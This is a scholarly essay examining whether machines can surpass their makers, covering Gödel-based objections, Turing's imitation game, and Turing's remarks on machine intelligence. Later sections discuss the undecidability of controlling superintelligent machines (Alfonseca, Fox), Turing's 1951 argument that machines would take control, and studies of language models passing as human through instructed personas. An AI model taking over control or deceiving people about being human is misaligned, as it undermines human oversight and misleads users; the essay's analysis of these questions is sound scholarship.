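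A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can answer every yes-or-no question, if only by guessing, and it can do much better than guess. Suppose a program is asked whether another program stops. It immediately answers "it runs for ever", then runs the other program and changes its answer to "it stops" if that program stops. It settles on the right answer in every case and changes its answer at most once. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because as long as the answer is "it runs for ever", nobody can tell whether it is final. The theorem rules out a machine that always gives the right answer and never has to take one back.

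Mathematicians do not meet that standard either. They publish false proofs and withdraw them. In his 1951 talk, Turing called the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power of sometimes hitting on an entirely new method. His only evidence was that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods, which is an observation about human temperament and doesn't establish a law about intelligence. But his reply does not depend on this claim. The objection holds that a machine must never be wrong but allows a person to be, and a fair comparison would apply the same rule to both.

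In the 1947 lecture, Turing also argued that it was unfair to expect more of a machine than of a man, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge. He wanted the machine to have contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards, whereas the machines in the theorems work alone from a fixed set of rules.

### Whether a person can see the answer

Even if the machine never makes mistakes, the person may also be unable to answer the question it cannot answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Nagel and Newman in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared. Given a description of a system S, a person can construct G and prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. But S can prove this too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that S is consistent, and he probably does not if S is very complicated.

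This is not a major obstacle for simple systems, because most mathematicians are confident that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The consistency of a machine that rivalled a mathematician would be much harder to judge. Its program might contain millions of instructions, and if it learned from experience, even its programmer might not know the rules it had ended up with.

Lucas replied that a machine meant to represent a mind must be consistent, because an inconsistent one would prove everything, and people do not believe everything. He admitted that people contradict themselves, but he regarded these contradictions as mistakes, like occasional malfunctions in a machine, and said that people correct their mistakes once they notice them. But people can overlook a contradiction for years. The German logician Gottlob Frege took great care to avoid contradictions, yet his axioms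 for arithmetic led to one, which he did not notice until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter in 1902.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that the argument leaves open whether a person is a machine, but can still establish that a person who is one cannot know both which machine he is and that its methods are sound. Penrose's conclusion leaves a similar gap, because mathematicians might be following a procedure that is sound but too complicated for them to recognise as sound, or one that is occasionally wrong. Penrose considered both possibilities and found them implausible, but the theorems do not exclude them.

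In 1950 Turing's short answer to the mathematical objection was that any particular machine has limits, but people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He did not want to dismiss the objection so lightly, since catching a machine in a wrong answer gives a person "a certain feeling of superiority". He thought the feeling was genuine but not very important, because people often give wrong answers themselves.

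Turing also pointed out that a person could feel superior only to the one machine over which he had scored his "petty triumph", never to all machines at once. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but then there might be other machines cleverer again. Even if, for every machine, someone can answer a question that it cannot, it does not follow that someone can answer questions that no machine can. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

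A machine could also defeat another machine in the way that Lucas's mathematician does. Constructing D from H is mechanical, and so is constructing G from S. A second machine could therefore read the description of the first, write down a question the first cannot answer, and supply the answer, on the same assumption that the first machine never makes mistakes. The second machine would have an unanswerable question of its own, but constructing it would require a description of that machine. Nobody has such a description of a human being, which gives people an advantage in this contest that has nothing to do with intelligence.

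In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the same kind of argument to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Anyone else can see that it is true and assert it consistently, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

### What Turing granted

People who read Turing as setting a limit on machines can quote his 1951 talk, where he came closest to this view. He said that Gödel's theorem, or a similar argument, shows that for any machine there are bound to be cases where it "fails to give an answer, but a mathematician would be able to". This concedes more than his short answer of the year before but doesn't contradict it, because a mathematician could answer the particular question that each machine can't and still have limits of his own.

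The context weakens the concession further. Turing was describing a machine that searches for a proof or disproof of a formula in *Principia Mathematica*, the formal system Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published in 1910–13. If neither exists, the machine runs indefinitely without producing a result. Turing did not think this very different from the behaviour of mathematicians, who had by then worked for hundreds of years on whether Fermat's last theorem is true. He granted that mathematicians have an advantage in some cases, but immediately added that the machine has the advantage of being reliable unless it breaks down.

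Earlier, in his doctoral thesis, written under Church and published in 1939, Turing had studied what happens when one keeps adding a system's unprovable Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom. Adding G to S gives a stronger system with an unprovable sentence of its own, which one can add in turn, and so on without end. According to Cooper, Turing found a hierarchy of such systems containing a proof of every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a machine can carry out the test. But there are many ways up the hierarchy, and recognising a good one requires a judgement that Turing did not know how to mechanise. He called this ability intuition and contrasted it with ingenuity, which Cooper takes to be what a clever program could supply.

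Maguire and colleagues cite this thesis as evidence that Turing believed the mind could take steps beyond any Turing machine. In the passage they quote, he defines intuition as making spontaneous judgements that do not result from "conscious trains of reasoning". An unconscious judgement can still come from a mechanical process in the brain, so the definition does not settle what he believed. Cooper also says Turing never implied that an ordinary Turing machine working without help could model the human mind. That is hard to reconcile with the 1951 talk, in which Turing argued that people could build machines to simulate the mind's behaviour very closely. Cooper can answer that these machines would have help, since Turing wanted to give them teachers and random tapes.

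Maguire and colleagues misread a 1948 passage by Turing. They quote him as making clear that human intelligence seems able to find ever more powerful methods, "'transcending' the methods available to machines". These words come from reason (d), an argument Turing stated so that he could answer it. Later in their article they quote part of his answer, that never making mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence".

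Maguire and colleagues also quote Turing's last article, from 1954, in which he wrote that computability results go some way towards showing the inadequacy of "reason" unsupported by common sense. They add that a Turing machine can never demonstrate common sense, but Turing does not say this in the passage they quote. He criticises reasoning from fixed rules alone, as he had in 1947, when he asked people to let machines make mistakes and learn.

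### What the maker cannot foresee

All these versions compare machines with people in general, so the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker depends on the argument's fourth step, that the maker has a human mind. That step adds very little. If the first three steps were right, a machine would fall short of any competent mathematician, including one who had never seen a computer, and if they are wrong, the fourth does not correct them. Neither theorem mentions a maker, and H fails because of how D uses H's answers, regardless of who wrote H or whether anyone did.

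One unanswerable question does not show that a machine is less intelligent overall than its maker. A program might be unable to answer that question and still prove more theorems, find better proofs and play better chess than the person who wrote it. The argument assumes that a single failure outweighs everything else, which its defenders would not accept for people.

Anyone who believes that a machine's output cannot go beyond what its maker knew must assume that the maker can foresee what the program will do. Turing's theorem counts against that assumption, because he showed that no fixed method can determine, for every program, even whether it will stop.

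For example, in 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach discussed with Euler what became one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Thus 4 = 2 + 2, 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. A beginner can write a program to look for an exception:

1. Start with the number 4.
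2. Try every pair of primes smaller than the number to see whether they add up to it, allowing a prime to be paired with itself.
3. If some pair does, add 2 to the number and go back to step 2.
4. If no pair does, print the number and stop.

The program stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true. The beginner understands every instruction, but neither he nor anyone else knows whether his program will stop. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but that does not settle whether the conjecture is true. Lander and Parkin likewise did not know whether their search would end until it succeeded in 1966.

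Goldbach's conjecture is a single question, so it is not an undecidable problem in Turing's sense. Somebody may yet prove or refute it, just as Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s. The example shows only that an author can know a program completely and still not know what it will do. Turing proved that no single method can remove this ignorance for all programs, however much time the author has. A maker who always worked by some fixed method therefore could not foresee everything that his possible machines would do. Defenders of the belief would have to show that he has some other way of foreseeing it.

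This unpredictability also affects programs less contrived than D. Hilbert also asked for a method that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By Cooper's account, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and finally Yuri Matiyasevich proved in the early 1970s that no such method exists. A program can search for a solution simply by trying one set of whole numbers after another and stopping when one works, but no single method can tell for every equation whether this search will end.

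Popular writers sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from Turing's machines. Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* argues that every computer is a Turing machine, that a Turing machine has very simple parts, and that its operation "can always be completely understood". The article counts a system as smart only if it can produce unexpected output after someone has fully understood its parts and their interactions, and concludes that no computer will ever be smart. Each step of a Turing machine is easy to understand, but Turing's theorem implies that understanding the steps does not always reveal the outcome, as the Goldbach program shows. If unexpected output is enough to make a system smart, many simple programs are already smart, which suggests that the test is poor.

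Strictly, Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A larger computer could in principle detect which of these happens. But by Turing's 1950 figures, the Manchester computer had about 10^50,000 possible states, and the larger computer might have to monitor it for about that many operations, so this method is of no practical use to the maker. Defenders of the mathematical objection also cannot consistently reject the assumption of unlimited memory, because their own argument depends on it.

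### What a maker can prove

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee, in general, that people could keep control of very intelligent machines. If a test could decide whether any given program will ever harm people, it could also decide whether any harmless program P stops. One could write a new program that first runs P and then does something harmful, and this program would do harm exactly when P stops. Since no test can decide whether P stops for every P, no test for harm can work for every program.

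This reasoning is an example of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the traits people care about may not depend on results alone. Rice's theorem does not apply to traits that depend on how a machine works. For example, two machines might always give the same outputs, but one of them writes a secret in its memory during each calculation and then erases it, so anyone watching the memory can read the secret. Fox would call only the other machine contained. Similarly, a machine that takes a year to answer every question might give the same answers as a fast one, but Fox doubts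 that anyone would call it intelligent, and if it were steering a bus, its delay could kill people.

Fox shows that one proof of impossibility is incomplete, but not that a general test exists. He proves that some traits outside Rice's theorem are also undecidable, and he expects containment to be one of them. His definitions are also open to dispute. Alfonseca and colleagues can say that they were asking whether the machine's actions harm people, and the argument from P still works for that question.

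No one disputes Fox's point that Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. An inspector who must judge whatever machine someone brings him cannot be right every time, but a maker can choose what to build. He can write a loop that counts down from 10 and prove that it stops, or give a machine a time limit that cuts off any calculation after one minute. He can restrict himself to designs he knows how to prove safe, although he may have to give up some useful ones.

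Being able to prove something about a machine does not make its maker more intelligent than the machine. A programmer can prove that a chess program he wrote will never make an illegal move and still lose every game to it.

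## The imitation game read as a limit on machines

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The game can be read as setting a limit on machines in two ways. A machine that only imitates people might seem to be a copy, with nothing in it that people lack. Or, since a machine succeeds when an interrogator takes it for a person, human intelligence might seem to be the highest level a machine can reach.

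### The game and its variants

Three people play the first version of the imitation game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Asked about the length of his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, a short women's cut, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

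Turing varied the game as the paper went on. Gonçalves counts four versions: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against a man, and one machine against another. Turing also mentioned a version without the second player. Examiners already used this version, called viva voce (an oral examination), to find out whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion".

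Commentators disagree about whether the machine was meant to pass for a woman in particular. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper, thinks it unlikely, partly because Turing said in 1952 that the machine had to pretend to be a man. On Copeland's account, the game between the man and the woman sets the standard, and the machine does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man.

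Turing also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification. Random guessing gives a 50 per cent chance, so a machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would still lose more games than it won. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, rightly treats the 70 per cent figure as part of a prediction and not as the criterion for passing.

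### The debates of 1949

Turing first tried the idea on chess. His 1948 report ends with an experiment that needs two rather poor chess players and a third man to work the paper machine. One player sits in a separate room and plays against either the other player or the machine, and Turing thought this player might find it quite difficult to tell which. In the same report, he wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive thing for a machine to do because it is "the most human of these activities", but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

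Gonçalves argues that two opponents at Manchester made Turing change from chess to conversation. One was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In his lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man", given in London in June 1949, Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. The Times reported the lecture and asked Turing for a reply. He said the comparison was a little unfair, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

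The other was Polanyi, who opened a seminar in Manchester's philosophy department on 27 October about the mind and the computing machine. He argued from Gödel's theorem that people can solve problems that machines cannot. The mathematician Max Newman answered that a machine could produce Gödel's sentences by following a rule, and that the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper. Turing stressed that a universal machine can turn itself into any other machine.

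The group met again in December. Jules Bogue, an industrialist who was there, joked in a Christmas card that a digital computer might have sorted out the arguments. Turing then went to dinner at Jefferson's house, and Jefferson probably gave him a copy of the lecture around that time. Turing marked two passages in it in pencil, the demand for a sonnet and one about Descartes, who held that a parrot repeats what it has been taught but never uses words to express its own thoughts.

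Turing answered Jefferson in his 1950 paper by imagining an examiner who questions a machine about its sonnet. The sonnet opens with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these "an easy contrivance".

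Gonçalves also has an explanation for the second player. Jefferson had discussed the mechanical tortoises of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, which moved towards or away from light. He imagined that a real tortoise would find such a machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves thinks that the woman in Turing's game has the same role as the real tortoise, which is to expose the impostor by comparison.

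This link is a conjecture, since Turing did not mention the tortoises in his paper. The explanation of why he gave up chess is also partly inference, because Polanyi's dismissal of chess comes from a book published in 1958, and Turing again suggested chess as a starting point at the end of the 1950 paper. But Turing was certainly answering Jefferson, whom he named and quoted at length. Jefferson and Polanyi said that machines could not do what people do, so Turing needed a test of whether one could. The test did not need to measure how far a machine might surpass people.

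### Imitation as copying

Anyone who takes imitation to be mere copying could argue as follows:

1. A machine that does well in the game imitates a person.
2. An imitation has nothing that its model lacks.
3. So the machine is at most as intelligent as a person.

Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that a machine cannot exceed its maker, because the machine could imitate someone other than its maker. A programmer who knows little about poetry might build a machine that discusses sonnets like a professor of English.

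The second premise is also false of many imitations. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives the example of nineteenth-century knitting frames, which made fabrics that an ordinary observer could not tell from handmade ones, in quantities no craftsman could match.

Of Turing's early critics, Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had attended the October seminar, came closest to this argument. In *Can Machines Think?*, Mays (1952) objected to Turing's statement that computers can mimic a human being doing calculations. He said that a programmer asks someone how he does arithmetic, translates the answer into a string of 1s and 0s, and puts it into the machine. Mays compared the result to a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a punched paper roll, and called the analogy precise. Another machine might do the programming, he said, but somebody would have had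 to program that one. He added that mimicking means imitating on purpose, so Turing was entitled to say only that the machine's behaviour resembled a person's.

Mays came close to stating the belief about makers. He wrote that a machine is an inferior type of animal, not "something superior to the men and women who design and construct it." He supported this with a remark by Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, that a machine is a minor organism designed to perform a single set of functions. That describes a loom fairly well, but it describes a universal machine poorly, because a universal machine's functions change with its program. Mays put his opinion forward against Turing, and he neither derived it from the imitation game nor thought that Turing had set such a limit.

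Mays did not deny that machines could outperform people. He thought someone could build a machine that did intelligence tests much faster than children, but that nobody would seriously call it intelligent. He cared about how an answer is reached. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into a newspaper has not exercised judgement. Mays also pointed out that Jefferson had asked for a sonnet written because of feelings, and that a machine could pass Turing's oral examination without having any. He was right, but his point concerns what goes on inside the machine and sets no limit on how good its sonnets could be.

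The pianola is also a worse example for him than he supposed. A roll that records a pianist's performance can only repeat it, but a composer can punch holes in a blank roll by hand. Conlon Nancarrow began doing this in the late 1940s and wrote music too fast and dense for any pianist to play.

### One machine imitating another

Gonçalves argues that Turing used "imitation" in a technical sense that came from his 1936 work. One machine imitates another if it produces the same output, as a universal machine does. In his later article, Gonçalves dates Turing's use of the word to the years after the war. During the war, Turing had broken the Enigma cipher by studying only the machine's behaviour.

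The best evidence for this is in the 1950 paper, where Turing has a digital computer play the imitation game against another machine that works in distinct steps. If the computer has enough storage and speed, the interrogator cannot tell the two machines apart.

He gives another example with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities, so its answers are slightly inexact. A computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π (about 3.1416). But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less, and the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. To imitate the analyser, a computer has to give less accurate answers than it can, since ENIAC had already calculated π to more than 2,000 decimal places in 1949.

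Imitating a machine can also take a much bigger machine. In June 1951 Turing wrote to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, about machines with a finite memory. Such machines eventually repeat themselves, so making one imitate another is easy in theory, but with the simplest method the imitator's size grows exponentially with the size of the machine it imitates. For instance, a machine with 20 binary digits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states, and an imitator that works from a complete list would need an entry for each.

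The technical sense does not cover everything in the game. A man who claims to have shingled hair is pretending, not reproducing the woman's workings step by step. Pretending does not limit him either, since he can still do everything he could before.

In another letter to Worsley from about the same time, which Gonçalves also prints, Turing discussed whether a computer could imitate a brain. He wrote that as long as people can describe neurons statistically, a large and fast enough computer could calculate random samples of what a mechanism made of them would do. He thought that any attempt to draw a sharp line between machines and brains would fail, and that the difference was largely one of quantity, though the storage needed might be more than anyone would ever have. He added that nobody would ever make a man that way: "It'll just be another species of the thinking genus." He was expecting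 a different kind of thinker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a mere copy. He did not say in the letter whether the new species would be cleverer than humans.

### A person as the highest mark

The complaint that the game treats human intelligence as the upper limit comes mainly from *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), a talk Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave at a leading conference on artificial intelligence. They wrote that the test does not admit "weaker, different, or even stronger forms of intelligence" than the human kind, and that it had harmed the field by narrowing its goals.

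There was some evidence that researchers took Turing's test as their goal. A 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined artificial intelligence as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass it. In the annual Loebner competition, judges tried to tell programs from people. One winning program was designed to mistype a word sometimes and then correct it at the speed of a human typist. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed and informative paragraphs.

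Hayes and Ford compared this kind of research to early attempts at flying machines, some of which had beaks or flapping wings. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on lift, power and control separately. Aeroplanes now fly at three times the speed of sound, although Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch. Mays had made a similar comparison in 1952, writing that people remember the eighteenth-century inventor Vaucanson for his loom rather than for his mechanical duck that ate and digested its food.

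Hayes and Ford wrote that machines already surpassed human intelligence in some respects and lagged behind it in others, so they did not think that machines must stay below people. They objected to making Turing's test a goal because it leads researchers to hide or disown the successes. They also overstated how hard the test was. They thought Turing had asked for a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time in conversations of about ten minutes, but he had forecast one that fools the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time in conversations of five minutes.

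In "The Turing Trap" (2022), as Gonçalves summarises it, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that when machines become better substitutes for workers, the workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. He prefers machines that add to what workers can do. Gonçalves doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly, since a knitting frame added to what its operator could do and also put several other people out of work. They disagree about who gains from capable machines, and neither position depends on a limit to how capable machines can become. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) likewise recommends a shift towards computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

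In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Blay Whitby (1996) blames Turing's readers, who he says turned the imitation game from an illustration into something like an operational definition of intelligence, one that gives no credit for partial success. As evidence, he says that Turing was always careful to call it a game, which is wrong because Turing also wrote "our test". But Whitby is right that Turing did not offer a definition. Turing said explicitly in 1952 that he was not trying to give one.

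These critics say that Turing's test leads others to aim too low, or at the wrong thing, but none of them attributes to him the view that machines cannot exceed people. Some readers did not see the test as a high standard. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* (1968), the computer HAL "could pass the Turing test with ease". A test's top mark does not limit the abilities of the people or machines that take it. A pupil who gets full marks in a test of twenty spellings may be able to spell thousands of words.

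### The odds against the machine

Turing himself raised the most important objection, that the game might be criticised because "the odds are weighted too heavily against the machine". A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well despite it.

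As Copeland explains, success in the game is therefore a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. Breathing without help is enough to show that a patient is alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A machine that fails the game may be less intelligent than a person, or it may be more intelligent in a way that reveals it is a machine. The result does not distinguish these cases, so the game cannot show that human intelligence is the most a machine can have.

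One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 into the hundreds column would make exactly this mistake. Turing did not point out the error or say whether the one answering was a man or a machine. But later in the paper he considered the claim that an interrogator could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

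To imitate a person well, the machine has to know which mistakes people make, and it has to be better at arithmetic than it appears. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing said that a machine in one of his imitation tests "would have to do quite a bit of acting". Desk calculators were already better than people at arithmetic, but the example still shows that he did not expect the game to reveal everything a good player could do.

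Gonçalves thinks Turing ruled out machines prepared specially for the game. He relies on a passage in which Turing expects a machine that has learned from experience to make mistakes as humans do, without special coaching. From this he concluded in 2024 that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test. But Turing also described a machine that makes deliberate mistakes and is "programmed for playing the game", and he told readers to reconcile the two passages. He therefore seems to have been willing to allow both kinds of machine.

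It is more doubtful that passing the game is enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1956 Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to everything an interrogator could type at every point in a conversation. It would pass, but only by looking up answers. Such a machine would fit the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker, because all its cleverness would have come from whoever wrote the replies.

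Nobody could build this imaginary machine. A short conversation of 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 possible symbols, could take about 10^1,477 forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Copeland answers that the machine would refute a definition, which has to hold in every conceivable case, but that Turing needed only a test that works in the actual world. There, a machine that passes a demanding version of the game has to work out most of its replies for itself.

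### Language models in the game

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report two studies using the three-party game Turing described, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent when these models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s program that answers with scripted phrases, and interrogators picked it in 23 per cent of its games.

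Earlier models had done less well. *Who are you?* cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4, given its best-performing instructions, to be human in 49.7 per cent of games. They judged real people to be human in 66 per cent. In a much larger game, more than 1.5 million players held two-minute chats with either a person or a machine. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent when the partner was a machine.

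Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine in only 27 per cent of its games and took it for the human in the other 73 per cent. Their accuracy was far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, though this result came about 25 years later than he expected. If they had been unable to tell the model from a person, they would have been right about half the time. So there was a difference between the model and the people, and interrogators took it as a sign of being human. A machine can therefore score higher than people even in this game, although being better at seeming human does not make it more intelligent.

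Jones and Bergen describe the persona as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This prescribes a manner rather than a lower level of ability, but a model could hardly keep up that manner while answering every question like an encyclopaedia. The persona made a large difference. In the Prolific study, the two models did about as well as people even without it, but in the study with undergraduates they did not.

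Someone who believes that a machine cannot exceed its maker could credit these wins to the people who wrote the instructions. On a similar point, Jones and Bergen grant that ELIZA's occasional success belongs partly to its programmers, and add that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. ELIZA's programmer wrote the phrases it used. Jones and Bergen told the models what sort of person to be, but the models had to compose their own answers to questions nobody had seen in advance.

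## What Turing wrote about machines surpassing people

A machine that does well in the imitation game only passes for a person. Turing discussed whether machines could do better than people in remarks he made elsewhere, almost every year from 1947 to 1953. Some are forecasts, some are hopes, and the best-known one follows from an assumption.

### From 1947 to 1950

Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls Turing's February 1947 talk to the London Mathematical Society the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In it, Turing divided the people who would work with his planned computer into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards. Hartree had been assuring the public that computers would take over labour but not thought. Turing replied that the masters too were "liable to get replaced" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Passed the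 Turing Test*), because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write a program that lets the computer carry it out alone. He expected some masters to protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

This is a forecast about jobs, and a machine can take over a programmer's routine work without being more intelligent than he is. But Turing went further in the same lecture, imagining a machine that altered its own instructions until nobody could recognise them. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but "had added much more by his own work".

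In the 1948 report, Turing treated rivals to mankind as a possibility but did not predict them. He wrote that everyone who admitted the possibility found it very disagreeable. He added that nobody could dispute that another animal species might, in theory, also supersede people. He doubted that any argument would persuade those who refused to consider a rival, but he thought that actually producing the machines "would probably have some effect".

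His reply to Jefferson in The Times in June 1949 was bolder. Besides the remark about sonnets, he told the reporter that the Manchester computer was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He gave no date and did not claim that machines would be superior, but his remarks still alarmed readers. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reports that a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that the machines might be hostile and cited Butler's *Erewhon*. A calmer response in the British Medical Journal suggested that Turing probably did not mean his remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously". Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, regretted the row and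 published a note asking only whether machines could imitate anything that deserved the name of thought, and if so how much.

The 1950 paper contains two dated forecasts, one about the imitation game and the other that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Neither is about machines surpassing people. On the last page, Turing wrote that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", which expresses a wish and sets no date. This leaves open the possibility that machines could win, but Turing did not say that they would. He then discussed whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English, and thought people should try both.

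He also mentioned the fear that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He did not respond by promising that people would remain superior to machines. He thought the objection was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and so tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

### The talks of 1951

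In "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede people, which he said nobody worries about because people have lived with these animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

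Turing's forecast is weak. He said when machines would overtake people if they ever did, allowing a thousand years, but not how likely this was. He made a much stronger claim about limits. He observed that speakers on the subject usually offered their listeners a little comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He said he could not offer such comfort, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set".

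Turing gave his other talk that year, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Each week a panel, whose regular members included Newman and Polanyi, questioned a guest. The heresy was to doubt the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which Turing called a commonplace that people usually accept without question.

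Turing sketched how a machine might learn to think. It would keep a chronological list of everything it had heard or said and every move it had made in games. It would use indexes to this list to find situations like the present one and check what it had chosen and whether the result was good or bad. A schoolmaster would tell it which results were good or bad by using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. When past cases disagreed, the machine could begin by following the majority. Much later, it might use its indexes to study how it made such choices and replace the crude rule its maker had given it with a more sophisticated one.

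The talk ends with the strongest thing Turing is known to have said on the subject. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Machines that closely simulate the human mind are possible.
2. People build some, in spite of great opposition.
3. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
4. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control.

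Turing already believed the machines were possible when he introduced this passage by assuming, "for the sake of argument", that they were a genuine possibility. Earlier in the talk he had put forward the same statement as "my contention", while admitting that only a machine's actual behaviour could prove it, if anything could. Read without that earlier statement, the phrase "for the sake of argument" makes everything after it sound unserious.

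Turing's two reasons for the third step were that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Both are reasons to expect machines to keep improving after a human being would have stopped. He called this step "probable", so it is a forecast, though it depends on the first two steps. The "feeble powers" are those of people in general, including whoever made the machines, so if he was right, machines would exceed their makers.

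The fourth step, that machines would take control, is the least supported of the four. It does not follow from the third alone, because a machine can be cleverer than its owners and still depend on them for electricity, as Turing recognised in the May broadcast. His only support for the fourth step was a reference to *Erewhon*, a novel in which the inhabitants destroy the machines before they can take control.

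### A hundred years, and a chess program

In January 1952 Turing took part in another BBC discussion, with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the test with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would take at least 100 years. His 1950 forecast of about fifty years was for a test with only five minutes of questions, and it allowed the machine to lose most of its games, so the longer estimate does not necessarily mean he had lost confidence.

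Turing's most direct statement about makers and machines comes from his chess essay in *Faster Than Thought*, a 1953 book about computers. It is less famous than either of the 1951 talks. Turing had written a set of rules for playing chess and worked through a game by hand. He described the rules' play as a caricature of his own, with similar oversights. He conceded that this might seem to support the "rather glib view" that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do themselves.

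He compared this with the statement that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. As far as he knew, both were untrue. (Some vipers do swallow prey heavier than themselves.) He thought people accept such statements because ordinary experience supports them, because it seems there ought to be a neat proof, and because nobody likes to admit that they cannot see what the proof is.

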